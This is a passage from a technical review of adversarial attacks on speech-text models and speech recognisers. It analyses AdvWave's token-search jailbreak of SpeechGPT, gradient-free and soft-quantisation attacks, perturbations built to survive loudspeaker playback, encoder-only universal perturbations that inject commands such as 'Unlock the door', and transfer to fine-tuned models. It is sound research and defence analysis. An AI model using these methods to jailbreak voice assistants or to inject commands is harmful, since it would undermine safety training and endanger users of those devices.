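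*WaveGuard* (2021), a study of defences for speech recognisers, tested a shortcut called the straight-through estimator. The software runs the real operation in the forward pass but, when computing gradients, treats the operation as if it left its input unchanged. This worked for filtering and for rounding the audio samples, where the output closely resembles the input. It failed when the defence converted the sound to a mel spectrogram and back, probably because the reconstructed waveform no longer matches the original sample by sample, so the researchers had to write a differentiable version of that conversion.

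An attacker can overcome this kind of obstacle with programming effort alone, so an extractor written in NumPy doesn't make a model more robust.

### A lookup with no slope

Rewriting the software can't help if the operation itself has no useful derivative. SpeechGPT, an early speech-text model, uses HuBERT to turn sound into vectors and then replaces each vector with a token. Its developers found the token centres in advance by clustering, a method that groups similar vectors. If x is the vector for one moment of sound and cᵢ are the centres, the token is

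I(x) = the i for which ‖x − cᵢ‖² is smallest.

The language model receives only the number i. A small change to x usually leaves the same centre nearest, so the token, the reply and the loss don't change. When x crosses the border between two regions, the token changes abruptly. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is therefore zero inside each region and undefined at the border.

*AdvWave* (Kang, Xu and Li, 2025) uses the term gradient shattering for the loss of gradients at an operation without a derivative. *SoK* (2020), an older survey of attacks on speech systems, describes the general problem, in which an attacker must either find a differentiable substitute for the operation or use a search that takes much more computation.

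### Choosing tokens, then shaping the sound

AdvWave splits the problem in two at the lookup. Phase I ignores sound and searches for a token sequence that makes the model give the target reply r. If A is the sequence of audio tokens and T the fixed sequence of text tokens, the objective is

A* = the A that minimises −log P( r | A, T ).

Audio tokens are vocabulary entries, just as text tokens are, so text attacks such as GCG can apply. AdvWave changes only a suffix after the spoken request. This keeps the request intact and avoids false successes in which the model answers a different question.

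Phase II looks for a waveform that the encoder and lookup will convert into A*. The language model is no longer involved, and the loss measures distances between the encoder's vectors and the centres, which do have gradients. For each frame j, let xⱼ be the encoder's vector and c* the centre of the token that Phase I chose. The alignment loss is a sum over frames of

max( ‖xⱼ − c*‖² − minᵢ ‖xⱼ − cᵢ‖² + α, 0 ),

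where the minimum covers all the other centres and α is a safety margin. A term reaches zero once the chosen centre is closer than every other by at least that margin.

In a constructed example with one frame and one dimension, token A has its centre at 0 and token B at 1. The frame's value x is 0.30, so it becomes token A, but Phase I chose token B. With a margin of 0.2, the alignment loss is max(1.2 − 2x, 0).

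| Value of x | Token | Loss on the target reply | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | A | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | A | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 0.55 | B | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | B | 0.5 | 0 |

At 0.30, the loss on the target reply gives the attack no gradient to follow, whereas the alignment loss has a constant slope of −2 until the frame is safely inside B's region.

The formula above differs from the one Kang and colleagues published, which has a maximum over the other centres where a minimum seems necessary. The preprint of *AdvWave* (2024) has the same maximum, under the name "retention loss". With only two centres, the two formulas give the same result. With a third centre at 3, the printed formula would compare B with the most distant alternative and give a loss of zero at 0.30, although the frame is still token A. SpeechGPT has 1,000 centres, so a distant one would nearly always be available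 and the optimisation would stop too soon. Kang and colleagues report that their loss worked much better than minimising the squared distance to the chosen centre. That would be surprising if the software used a maximum, so the error is probably only in the printed formula.

A real Phase II is harder than the example because HuBERT's attention covers the whole recording. Adjusting the sound for one frame can push another across a border, even a frame in the original request.

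### Target replies and car horns

AdvWave chooses a separate target reply for each request and model. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o first rewrites the harmful request as several harmless ones with the same structure. A speech synthesiser reads these to the model under attack, and GPT-4o then adapts the typical opening of that model's answers to the original request. SpeechGPT, for example, often repeats the question before answering, while Qwen2-Audio tends to answer directly.

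These targets gave higher success rates than the fixed target "Sure!" on all three models tested. But a single word of agreement is a weak target, as Zou and colleagues explained for text attacks, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of restating the request from the benefit of imitating the model's style.

The attack also tries to make its suffix resemble an everyday noise, a car horn by default. Phase II minimises

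alignment loss + λ · stealth loss,

where λ sets the balance between the two. To compute the stealth loss, the attack asks Qwen2-Audio whether the clip is simply a car horn and penalises it for any answer but yes. Gradient descent may satisfy such a classifier without producing a sound that people would recognise as a horn, because fooling audio models is exactly what it does well. Human judgement is therefore essential.

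Kang and colleagues had two annotators rate how much each altered clip sounded as if it contained only natural background noise. They averaged this rating with scores for the loudness of the added sound and the similarity of the spectrograms. The attacked clips scored 0.70 to 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.23 to 0.49 for text jailbreaks read aloud. Adding the stealth loss raised the score without much effect on the attack's success. An average of about 0.71 doesn't support the abstract's claim that the audio is "indistinguishable from natural sounds". The paper doesn't report the human ratings separately, though they would be the best evidence.

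### AdvWave's white-box results

The experiments used all 520 AdvBench requests, read by a synthetic voice. One measure of attack success counts any reply that contains no stock refusal phrase. The other uses a language model trained to judge whether a reply is harmful and answers the request.

| Model | No attack, no refusal phrase | No attack, judge | AdvWave, no refusal phrase | AdvWave, judge | Best text jailbreak read aloud, judge |
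|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 6.5% | 5.3% | 64.3% | 60.3% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.7% | 1.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA-Omni | 92.8% | 52.3% | 98.1% | 75.1% | 54.6% |

*Success rates from Kang and colleagues.*

LLaMA-Omni complied with about half of the requests without an attack, as it did in Fang and colleagues' test, so it probably had little safety training for an attack to overcome. AdvWave raised its compliance rate by 23 percentage points, compared with 87 for Qwen2-Audio and 55 for SpeechGPT.

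Only the result on SpeechGPT is evidence that the two-phase method works. Peng and colleagues classify Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni as models that pass continuous vectors to the language model, so an attack on them has no lookup to get past. Kang and colleagues say that attacking such models takes only ordinary gradient descent on the waveform, though their paper presents discretisation as a general feature of speech-text models.

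Even for SpeechGPT, the experiment doesn't show that splitting the problem in two is better than approximating the missing derivative. The rival attacks were text jailbreaks computed on related language models and read aloud by a synthesiser, and none of them computed a gradient through the lookup by another method.

AdvWave's best-known success rates come from a black-box version that rewords requests and uses no gradients, so they say nothing about this problem.

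### A token search that needs no gradients

In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) attacked SpeechGPT in a similar way but did not use gradients to choose the tokens. They turned a spoken request into tokens, appended 200 random ones, and improved these one position at a time. At each position, they sampled some replacement tokens, measured the loss on the target reply for each, and kept the one with the lowest loss. The search resembles GCG, except that GCG uses a gradient to rank the candidate tokens.

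This is a grey-box attack by this report's definitions, although the paper's title calls it white-box. The attacker doesn't see the model's parameters or gradients, but does need the tokeniser, the vocoder (which turns tokens back into sound), the prompt template, and the exact loss on a reply the attacker chooses. A commercial service that returned only text or speech would not provide this loss.

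The vocoder turns the chosen tokens into a recording, but SpeechGPT may convert that recording into different tokens. The attack therefore adds noise to the recording and adjusts the noise until the tokens match. The match was noticeably worse with a noise budget below about 0.04. With a budget of 0.1, more than 93% of attacks succeeded, but that is a tenth of full scale, far above the budgets in most attacks on continuous models. Ma, Luo and colleagues note that they often have to add noise to the whole recording, which makes it sound worse.

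The main test used 60 questions, ten in each of six categories, and relied mostly on people to judge the replies.

| Input to SpeechGPT | Average success |
|---|---|
| Spoken request, no attack | 23% |
| Request within a hand-written fictional story | 75% |
| Optimised tokens only, with no spoken request | 83% |
| Spoken request followed by optimised tokens | 89% |

*From Ma, Luo and colleagues. The story is the better of two hand-written attacks.*

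The paper calls the tokens-only version "random noise", which is misleading because the search optimises every token. The tokens-only version needed 262 rounds on average, compared with 363 for the full attack. Its high success rate shows that audio tokens can steer SpeechGPT even when the recording contains no intelligible request.

The exact rates deserve some caution. The 95% success rate for illegal activity is impossible with one attempt at each of ten questions, so the researchers must have counted repeated attempts in some way. The 14-point advantage over a hand-written story corresponds to about eight questions. SpeechGPT answered 23% of plain spoken requests here but only 5% in Kang and colleagues' tests, so the two success rates are not directly comparable.

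### Estimating the missing derivative

An attacker can also backpropagate through the whole model by using a substitute for the lookup's derivative. The simplest substitute is the straight-through estimator. Developers use it to train models with lookups, as *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken language* (2021) explains, because training needs gradients too.

The estimator assumes that a change in the vector entering the lookup produces an equal change in the vector leaving it. This is reasonable when the lookup returns a nearby centre, but less so in a model like SpeechGPT, where the token number selects a vector from the language model's own table. That vector need not resemble the encoder's vector or even have the same length. Chen and colleagues, whose attacks cover models with discrete and hybrid inputs, instead estimate the gradient by sampling.

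*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) warns that the straight-through estimator can give weak or misleading directions, since it ignores which centre the lookup selects. It proposes SoftVQ-PGD, which replaces the nearest centre with a weighted average of all of them while computing the attack:

soft output = Σᵢ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp( −‖x − cᵢ‖² / τ ).

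The temperature τ controls how strongly the nearest centre dominates. In the example with centres at 0 and 1, a frame at 0.30 gives token B a weight of 12% at a temperature of 0.2, and the soft output has a slope of about 1. At a temperature of 0.05, the weight falls to 0.03% and the slope to about 0.01. Lowering the temperature matches the real lookup more closely but brings back the vanishing gradient, so getting a strong gradient means using a model that behaves less like the real one. The finished recording must still work with the original lookup.

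If any change to the tokens is enough, the attacker can ignore the lookup. Zhang, Mi and colleagues compute a perturbation that moves the encoders' continuous vectors away from their original values, measured by cosine similarity, and let the tokens change as a result. This can make a transcript wrong, but the attacker can't use it to choose a particular reply.

### Does tokenisation protect a model or only hide its gradients?

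A lookup removes some perturbations. In the example, changing a frame at 0.30 by less than 0.2 has no effect, whereas a continuous front-end would pass on at least part of the change. The amount of protection depends on how close real frames are to a border.

The measurements in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* suggest that many speech features lie very close to a boundary between tokens. Zhang and colleagues' attack changed 99.88% of the tokens from S3Tokenizer, a widely used speech tokeniser, while random noise of equal energy changed 56%. S3Tokenizer was one of the models they used to compute the attack, so this is a white-box result. A changed token does not always mean a changed word, because neighbouring tokens can represent similar sounds. Still, a front-end that changes more than half of its tokens under random noise does not reliably round small perturbations away.

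Peng and colleagues favour tokens for a different reason. They argue that a model trained on interleaved audio and text tokens carries its text safety training over to speech more easily, and they call this design the most promising path to robust models. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, which converts each 80 milliseconds of speech into one token. They report that it answered 18.7% of harmful requests in text and 19.5% in speech, although another table in the paper lists 26.4% for speech. LLaMA-Omni, which has a continuous front-end, answered 9.6% in text and 58.9% in speech.

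Their results for all the open models are less favourable to tokens. The table shows how often each model answered 246 harmful requests read aloud, with no perturbation:

| Front-end | Models and success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete tokens | SpeechGPT 20.7%, GLM-4-Voice 26.4%, Spirit LM 27.2% | 24.8% |
| Continuous vectors | Qwen2-Audio 7.3%, DiVA 7.7%, Freeze-Omni 13.0%, VITA-1.5 14.6%, SALMONN 38.6%, VITA-1.0 41.5%, LLaMA-Omni 58.9% | 25.9% |

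*Rates from Peng and colleagues; averages calculated from them.*

The averages for continuous and tokenised models are almost equal, and four of the seven continuous models were safer than every tokenised one. Qwen2-Audio was about as safe in speech (7.3%) as in text (6.9%), so a continuous front-end doesn't have to weaken safety training. Peng and colleagues note that SpeechGPT and Spirit LM understand speech relatively poorly, which could make them seem safer than they are.

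These figures are for ordinary speech, so they can't show how well tokenised models withstand computed perturbations. The closest evidence is that AdvWave succeeds less often on SpeechGPT (60%) than on Qwen2-Audio (88%). Kang and colleagues attribute SpeechGPT's resistance to extensive training on user conversations, and the two models also use different encoders and language models. A fair test would train the same language model with each kind of front-end, give both the same safety training, and attack each with the best available method.

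Without such a test, the evidence suggests that tokenisation mainly hides gradients. Attackers have bypassed the lookup by searching for tokens directly, and two teams using different searches each jailbroke SpeechGPT on most requests. The lookup does make attacks harder, since the attacker has to find both a suitable token sequence and a sound that produces it. It may also force the attacker to use louder noise, but nobody has measured that with everything else held equal.

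## Do perturbations survive compression, filtering and playback through the air?

A perturbation computed for one sound file usually stops working once a loudspeaker plays it and a phone records it. Two research teams overcame this by computing their perturbations on many randomly distorted copies of the sound. Their attacks worked through the air, but the perturbations were loud and the teams used few devices.

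### What each stage removes

An audio file uploaded to a service may go through only a resampler and a codec, but a sound that an attacker plays near someone else's phone can go through every stage in this table.

| Stage | Effect on the perturbation |
|---|---|
| Loudspeaker | Weakens very low and very high frequencies, and distorts loud sounds |
| Room | Adds echoes, which blur each moment into the next |
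| Microphone | Adds its own noise and favours some frequencies over others |
| Noise suppression | Weakens steady or quiet sound between and beneath the words |
| Voice-activity detection | Cuts out stretches that it classifies as containing no speech |
| Lossy codec, such as MP3 or AAC | Stores quiet sounds coarsely, or drops them, where louder ones mask them |
| Neural codec, such as EnCodec | Rebuilds the sound from a short code, losing details that the code can't represent |
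| Resampling | Removes everything above half the new sampling rate |
| Wrong starting moment | Changes how the perturbation lines up with the speech and with the front-end's windows |

A traditional phone line carries roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz. If a perturbation has equal energy at all frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, about 39% of that energy gets through. The attack can lose a much larger share of its effect than of its energy, because the parts of a finished perturbation depend on one another. Chen, Kim and colleagues found this dependence when they removed a single frequency band.

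Lossy codecs do the most damage to the perturbations that listeners are least likely to notice. MP3 and AAC save space where a loud sound masks a quieter one at a nearby frequency, and attackers who use models of human hearing hide their perturbations in the same places. Chen, Wang and colleagues left these perturbations out of their comparison of methods because earlier work had shown that simple filtering easily removes them.

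A room's impulse response, h, is what a microphone would record, echoes included, after a single click from the loudspeaker. If the loudspeaker plays x + δ, the microphone receives the convolution (x + δ) ∗ h, a sum of many delayed and weakened copies of the signal. Early echoes affect the carrier and the perturbation alike, so the two stay roughly aligned. Later echoes extend into other spectrogram windows, because a room can reverberate for several hundred milliseconds and Whisper's windows last only 25.

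A perturbation is much harder to align with speech when it comes from a loudspeaker and the speech comes from a person elsewhere in the room. The effect of a quiet perturbation depends on its phase relative to the speech, and at 1,000 hertz a delay of half a millisecond turns an increase in energy into a decrease. Sound travels 17 centimetres in that time, so moving the loudspeaker that far can reverse the effect.

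Distortion sometimes helps an attacker. Feng and colleagues made random edits to harmful spoken requests, including added noise, echo, codec conversion and silence, without computing any perturbation. The share of requests that drew an unsafe reply from ten open models rose from 7.1% to 22.3%. An attack counted as successful if any of several edited copies worked, so part of the increase comes from having more attempts.

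### Averaging over random distortions

Attackers prepare for the channel by simulating it. At each step of the optimisation, the software draws M random distortions t₁ … t_M, such as time shifts, added noise or room echoes. It applies each one to the perturbed recording and minimises the average loss

L(δ) = −(1/M) · Σₘ log P( r | tₘ(x + δ), p ),

where r is the target reply and p the written prompt. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation. It works like the computation of a universal perturbation, with distortions in place of recordings. The gradient has to pass through each distortion, which is easy for shifts, added noise and convolution but harder for codecs, because they round values.

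A perturbation usually has to be louder to survive compression, filtering and playback through the air. For example, an attacker might want to raise the energy of someone's speech at 1,000 hertz without knowing exactly when the perturbation will start. The increase would be nearly proportional to the perturbation's amplitude if the timing were perfect, but part of it averages out when the timing varies randomly.

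| Largest timing error, early or late | Average increase that remains | Amplitude needed to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 × |
| 0.125 ms | 90% | 1.1 × |
| 0.25 ms | 64% | 1.6 × |
| 0.375 ms | 30% | 3.3 × |
| 0.5 ms | 0% | – |

In the last row, only the perturbation's own energy still raises the average, and that energy grows with the square of the perturbation's amplitude. Suppose the speech has an amplitude of 1 and the perturbation 0.01. The energy rises by about 2% with perfect timing, but by only 0.01% on average with unknown timing. To reach 2% on average with unknown timing, the perturbation would need an amplitude of 0.14, which is 14 times as large.

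An attacker can play the sound while the user is silent, so that it doesn't have to line up with any speech.

### AudioJailbreak: a sound played after the question

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, studied two kinds of attacker. The strong attacker is the user, who controls the whole recording and wants an answer to a harmful request. The weak attacker is someone else, who can only play a sound after the user has finished speaking and doesn't know in advance what the user will ask.

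In the main tests, the weak attacker tries to make the model ignore the question and reply with a fixed, rude refusal. This is easier than a jailbreak, because the attacker chooses the entire reply and safety training rarely covers this case. The two attackers' success rates are therefore not directly comparable.

For the weak attacker, the model receives

u ⊕ s ⊕ ( (a + δ) ∗ h ),

where u is the user's question, s a random silence of up to 100 milliseconds, a the attacker's carrier and h a room impulse response. The loss is an average over several questions and five rooms, drawn afresh at each step. In the basic version, the carrier is a spoken instruction to give the chosen reply. Other versions speed up this instruction or replace it with harmless speech, sound effects or music.

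Because of the silence, the attack still works when playback is delayed. Chen, Song and colleagues built a device that detects the end of a question and starts a smart speaker about 25 milliseconds later. In digital tests on Qwen-Audio, the predecessor of Qwen2-Audio, success stayed near 100% for every delay from 0 to 100 milliseconds. Averaging over questions was just as important. A sound computed with one question almost never worked on others, but averaging over five questions at each step gave at least 73% success on new ones.

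When the attacks were played as sound files, the strong attacker succeeded at least 46% of the time and the weak attacker nearly always, across eight models. MP3 and AAC compression reduced the strong attacker's success rate, though it stayed above 20%, while the weak attacker's stayed above 90%. Part of this difference may be because some of the weak attacker's carriers worked even without a perturbation, and codecs preserve spoken instructions well.

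The playback tests took place in one room, 10 metres by 4, with noise from an air conditioner, a clock, traffic and conversation outside. A smart speaker played the attack, and an iPhone 15 Plus recorded it. For the weak attacker, a second loudspeaker played the user's question.

On Qwen-Audio, the strong attacker succeeded on 88% of requests from 2 metres away. The weak attacker succeeded on all questions when the two loudspeakers were on opposite sides of the phone, a metre from it, and on 70% when they were on the same side, 60 degrees apart. These figures count a request as a success if at least one of ten attempts worked. When the optimisation didn't simulate rooms and their echoes, the weak attacker never succeeded, even though the method set no limit on the perturbation's loudness.

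Success fell with distance on all eight models:

| Distance | Attempts that succeeded | Questions with at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 66–84% | 94–100% |
| 2 metres | 40–68% | 40–92% |
| 3 metres | 22–44% | 30–70% |

*Weak attacker, lowest and highest results among eight models, from Chen, Song and colleagues.*

Repeating an attempt helps less than it would if attempts were independent. On Qwen-Audio at 3 metres, 22% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten independent attempts would produce at least one success on about 92% of questions, but only 30% had one. Success seems to vary mostly between questions, or between recordings of them, rather than between attempts at the same question.

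The strong attacker's 88% is probably based on very few requests. Chen, Song and colleagues started with 50 but left out those that the model already answered without an attack. On Qwen-Audio, the success rates in their digital tests are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that only eight requests remained and that 88% would be seven out of eight.

The playback tests also used only the basic carriers, so anyone nearby could hear a harmful request or a strange instruction. In a listening study, 30 participants judged 83% of the strong attacker's basic recordings to contain harmful instructions. Music and sound effects hid the intent much better, but the playback tests didn't include them.

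### Noise that contains no speech

Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, computed noises of two and four seconds to make Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen", either alone or followed by an order to delete calendar events or to send money. The noise was the model's only input, with no user's voice or written prompt. When given to the model as files, noises with a budget of 0.01 or 0.1 produced the exact phrase in ten out of ten replies for each of the three phrases at both lengths.

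For playback, the researchers used a budget of 0.1, the speaker of an HP Chromebook and an iPhone 15. They don't give the distance or describe the room. During optimisation, they combined up to three distortions: shifting the noise in time, adding random noise, and removing random frequency bands (SpecAugment).

| Distortions during optimisation | Success after playback |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Time shifts | 0% |
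| Time shifts and random noise | 0% |
| Time shifts and missing frequency bands | 70% |
| All three | 100% |

*From Sadasivan and colleagues.*

Removing random frequency bands prevents the attack from relying on any one of them. This probably matters because small loudspeakers and microphones reproduce some frequencies poorly. The method works without simulating echoes, so room impulse responses are not always necessary, though at a short distance there may have been little echo.

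The percentages come from ten replies that the model generated with different random seeds, so they measure randomness in the model's output and give little idea of how much success would vary from one playback to the next. The attack also only made the model write a phrase. It did not activate an assistant, delete anything or send money, and Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their test leaves out wake-word detection and password checks.

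They then distorted the "Hey Qwen" noise in ways that the optimisation had not covered, using both the original file and the phone recording.

| Further distortion | Success, original file | Success, phone recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate changed by 20%, up or down | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling rate changed by 40%, up or down | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25% to 75% strength | 100% | 100% |
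| Noise reduction at full strength | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits per second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits per second | 50% | 0% |

*From Sadasivan and colleagues.*

The noise still worked after being played through the air and recorded, but the recording failed under several distortions that the original file withstood. Raising the sampling rate and then restoring it would lose almost nothing, so the failure after a 40% increase suggests that the model received the sound at the wrong speed and pitch, a harsher change than ordinary resampling.

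In a separate experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues tested noise that plays while someone is speaking and is meant only to spoil the transcript. They computed the noise on 100 short clips and tried it on 2,000 others. Here loudness made a large difference. With a budget of 0.01, the transcripts differed from the clean recordings' transcripts by 28% of words, compared with 21% for random noise of similar loudness. With a budget of 0.1, the difference was 55% for the computed noise and still 21% for random noise. This fits the constructed example, in which a quiet perturbation has little reliable effect on speech that the attacker can't predict.

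The researchers also played this noise through the air together with 25 recorded sentences. The model's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain it was about its own words, averaged 14.1 with the computed noise and 3.0 with random noise. Instructing the model to ignore background noise lowered these averages only to 12.0 and 2.5. The computed noise clearly disturbed the model, but perplexity doesn't measure how many words were wrong, and the paper gives no word error rate for the playback test.

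Neither team measured how much louder a perturbation has to be to survive playback. Sadasivan and colleagues found that a budget of 0.01 was enough for their targeted noises to work as audio files, but they only played noises with a budget of 0.1 through the air. In Gupta and colleagues' *I am bad*, playback weakened the one inaudible perturbation more than the others, which is the clearest evidence that quiet perturbations are fragile.

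### Phones and voice agents

Between them, the playback tests by Chen, Song and colleagues and by Sadasivan and colleagues describe only one room, and they used two loudspeakers to play the attacks and two closely related iPhones to record them. In both cases, the researchers gave the phone's recording to the model afterwards, so the sound never passed through a live assistant's voice detection, noise suppression or streaming codec. These stages could matter a great deal, since full-strength noise reduction and EnCodec each stopped Sadasivan and colleagues' recorded noise.

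A live assistant may also start answering before the attacker's sound begins. Chen, Song and colleagues argue that this wouldn't prevent the attack, because assistants that allow interruptions keep taking in audio while they reply. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) attacks a speech recogniser, not a speech-text model, but it usefully measures the errors that occur when clean speech is played through the air. The attack alters features of the speech and uses a vocoder to turn them back into sound. The researchers played clean and attacked speech through a loudspeaker and recorded both on smartphones indoors. The word error rate was 7.45% for the clean speech and 78.23% for the attacked speech, so playback itself caused few of the errors. However, causing a wrong transcript is much easier than causing a chosen reply. The researchers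 kept the volume fixed and pointed the phone's microphone at the loudspeaker, leaving other rooms, distances and noise levels to future work.

A perturbation can also resemble an echo. Instead of adding noise, Chen, Wang and colleagues compute short echo patterns and apply them to the carrier. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio was 29 to 30 dB, compared with 10 to 15 dB for an ordinary perturbation with a limit on each sample. The comparison favours the echo method because it measures the attacked recording against a carrier that already has natural reverberation, so it leaves out the change from a dry recording to an echoing one, which a listener might notice. The team attacked commercial voice agents only by sending them sound files and did not test phones or smart speakers, so it isn't clear whether the artificial echoes would still work once a room adds its own.

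Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, tested disguised spoken commands instead of computed perturbations. They sped the commands up, translated them into another language, made them sound like noise or moved them to ultrasonic frequencies, and played them while the user was talking. When they digitally mixed foreign-language commands into the user's speech, 11 models followed them 72% of the time on average. When played through the air, inaudible commands weakened more with distance than audible ones, such as those in a foreign language. The researchers also tried selected attacks on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI phone, with volunteers as users. They caution that their playback results apply to the devices and settings they tested.

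Spoken commands are more likely than computed noise to survive compression, filtering and playback, because microphones, codecs and noise suppressors are designed to preserve speech. In Chen, Song and colleagues' playback tests, an older jailbreak that reads a hand-written story aloud succeeded about as often through the air as it did as a file.

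## Do perturbations transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect?

Perturbations often transfer between models that share weights, and much less often between models that don't. An attacker who can't inspect a company's model may still be able to download its encoder, or the public model that the company started from, and use that as the surrogate. Most of the strong results are for attacks that make speech recognisers produce wrong transcripts. The evidence that jailbreaks of speech-text models transfer is much weaker.

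### Why a perturbation might carry over

An attack follows the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so its effect on the victim depends on how often the victim's gradient has the same signs. Let sᵢ be the surrogate's gradient for audio sample i and vᵢ the victim's, both for the same target reply. The attacker adds −ε · sign(sᵢ) to each sample. To a first approximation, this changes the victim's loss by

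−ε · Σᵢ vᵢ · sign(sᵢ).

If all the vᵢ have the same size and a share q of the signs match, the effect is 2q − 1 times that of an attack computed on the victim itself. In the worked example, with 80,000 samples and a budget of 0.001, full access raised the probability of agreement from 5% to 73%. A transferred perturbation does less:

| Signs that match | Shift in log-odds | Probability that the victim agrees | Budget needed to reach 73% |
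|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 73% | 0.001 |
| 75% | 2.0 | 27% | 0.002 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 10% | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0 | 5% | – |

A transferred perturbation therefore usually has to be louder than one computed on the victim model. An attacker who stops as soon as the perturbation works on the surrogate leaves no margin for the audio samples where the two models' gradients have different signs. Real gradients also vary in size, so matching signs at a few moments with large gradients can matter more than the table suggests.

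Shared weights are the most obvious reason for gradients to match. If two models contain the same encoder, a perturbation that greatly changes the encoder's output will change the input to both language models. Models without shared weights may still learn similar features from similar speech, and front-ends that compute the same kind of spectrogram have the same sensitivity to phase and to quiet passages. Gradients match less often when the front-ends, encoders and decoders differ, and a token lookup can discard the perturbation's effect altogether.

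Whether a perturbation transfers also depends on the attacker's goal. Many different changes to a recording will spoil a transcript, but a jailbreak or a chosen sentence requires one particular kind of reply. A perturbation that only partly suits the victim model can easily fail to produce that reply.

### A shared encoder

Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, consider an attacker who has a model's audio encoder but not its language model. Their attack, U-TLSA, makes the encoder's output vectors for any recording almost the same as those for a sentence the attacker has chosen.

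A speech synthesiser first reads the chosen sentence aloud, giving a recording z. The attacker passes z through the encoder E and stores the resulting T vectors. Projected gradient descent then looks for one universal perturbation that minimises the average, over many carriers x, of

(1/T) · Σₜ ( 1 − cos( E(x + δ)ₜ, E(z)ₜ ) ).

This loss is zero when every vector for the perturbed recording points the same way as the matching vector for the chosen sentence. No gradient passes through the language model. In a speed test, skipping the language model halved the memory needed and made each step 3.7 times as fast as in an attack on the whole model. Ziv and colleagues don't report how often the attack on the whole model succeeded, so we don't know how skipping the language model affects the success rate.

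One attack on the encoder of Qwen2-Audio used a perturbation budget of 0.02. It used audiobook recordings to compute a separate perturbation for each of three sentences, and each perturbation was tested on 1,000 recordings from each of three other collections.

| Recordings | "Hey Qwen" | "Unlock the door" | "I will delete your data" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone-style enquiries | 78.1% | 97.7% | 92.0% |
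| Other audiobooks | 79.4% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| One-second keywords | 61.0% | 85.5% | 93.6% |
| Average | 72.8% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

*Success rates from Ziv and colleagues.*

Random noise with the same budget never succeeded. Ziv and colleagues suggest that "Hey Qwen" did worst on the keyword recordings partly because one second gives the perturbation little time to work. But the longest sentence did best on those recordings, which doesn't fit this explanation.

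An attack counted as successful if Qwen2-Audio's transcript matched the chosen sentence, with some leeway for the spelling of "Qwen". A successful attack therefore made the model transcribe words that nobody had spoken, which would be serious if an assistant acted on them. But the attacks did not have to overcome any refusals. If an attacker chose a harmful request as the sentence, the language model would receive roughly the same input as if a person had spoken it, and its safety training could still make it refuse. The experiments therefore do not establish the conclusion that safety measures after the encoder are insufficient.

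The paper also tests only one model, and the attacker had access to its encoder. Ziv and colleagues argue that many commercial products reuse public encoders, so one perturbation could threaten all of them. This is plausible, but developers can fine-tune an encoder, and adapters differ. A test on a second model with the same encoder would show how much these differences matter.

### A fine-tuned descendant

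Companies often download a public speech recogniser, train it further on their own recordings and keep the result private. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether keeping the model private protects it from attack. The attacker has the public model, does not query the private one while computing the perturbation, and aims only to make the transcript wrong.

The base models were MMS-1B, two versions of Whisper, and a version of wav2vec 2.0, an encoder that, like HuBERT, learns from speech without transcripts. The researchers fine-tuned each on about 30 hours of speech in Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. They kept the signal-to-perturbation ratio at 27 dB or more, which limits the perturbation to about 1/22 of the speech's amplitude.

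| Recogniser | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, perturbations from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 24.5% | 136.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

*Averages over four models and three languages, from Nafez and colleagues; the first row is calculated from their results.*

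Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the damage by about a third, but the word error rate was still 92.6%, which makes a transcript useless. Part of the reduction is probably because the fine-tuned models are better at these languages, since they also made a third fewer errors on clean speech.

More training data hardly helped against the attack. The researchers fine-tuned two of the models on up to 1,000 hours of speeches from the Polish parliament. As the training data grew from 30 to 1,000 hours, the word error rate on clean speech kept falling, but the rate under attack fell by only four or five percentage points, to about 82%. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, and the ordinary training loss does not train the model to respond differently to adversarial perturbations.

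### Training a descendant to resist its base model

Adversarial fine-tuning adds perturbed recordings to the training data, with the correct transcripts. In the standard version, the developer computes each perturbation on the model as it stands at that point in training. For a small budget ε, the model then learns to minimise approximately

loss on clean speech + ε · Σᵢ |vᵢ|,

where vᵢ is the model's own gradient. The sum is small only if the model has little sensitivity to any sample, which is a great deal to ask of a recogniser.

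Nafez and colleagues point out that an attacker with only the base model can't exploit every weakness. They therefore compute the training perturbations on the frozen base model, whose gradient is sᵢ. The objective becomes approximately

loss on clean speech + ε · Σᵢ vᵢ · sign(sᵢ).

Suppose a recording has three samples, v is (2, −1, 1), and the signs of s are (+, +, −). The standard penalty is 4ε. The new penalty is (2 − 1 − 1)ε = 0, so the base model's perturbation has no first-order effect on the loss. An attacker who knew v could still raise the loss by 4ε.

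This change accounts for most of the improvement. In the nine combinations of model and language where the researchers tested it alone, the word error rate under attack was 27.3%, compared with 42.6% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. The complete method was slightly worse, at 28.4%.

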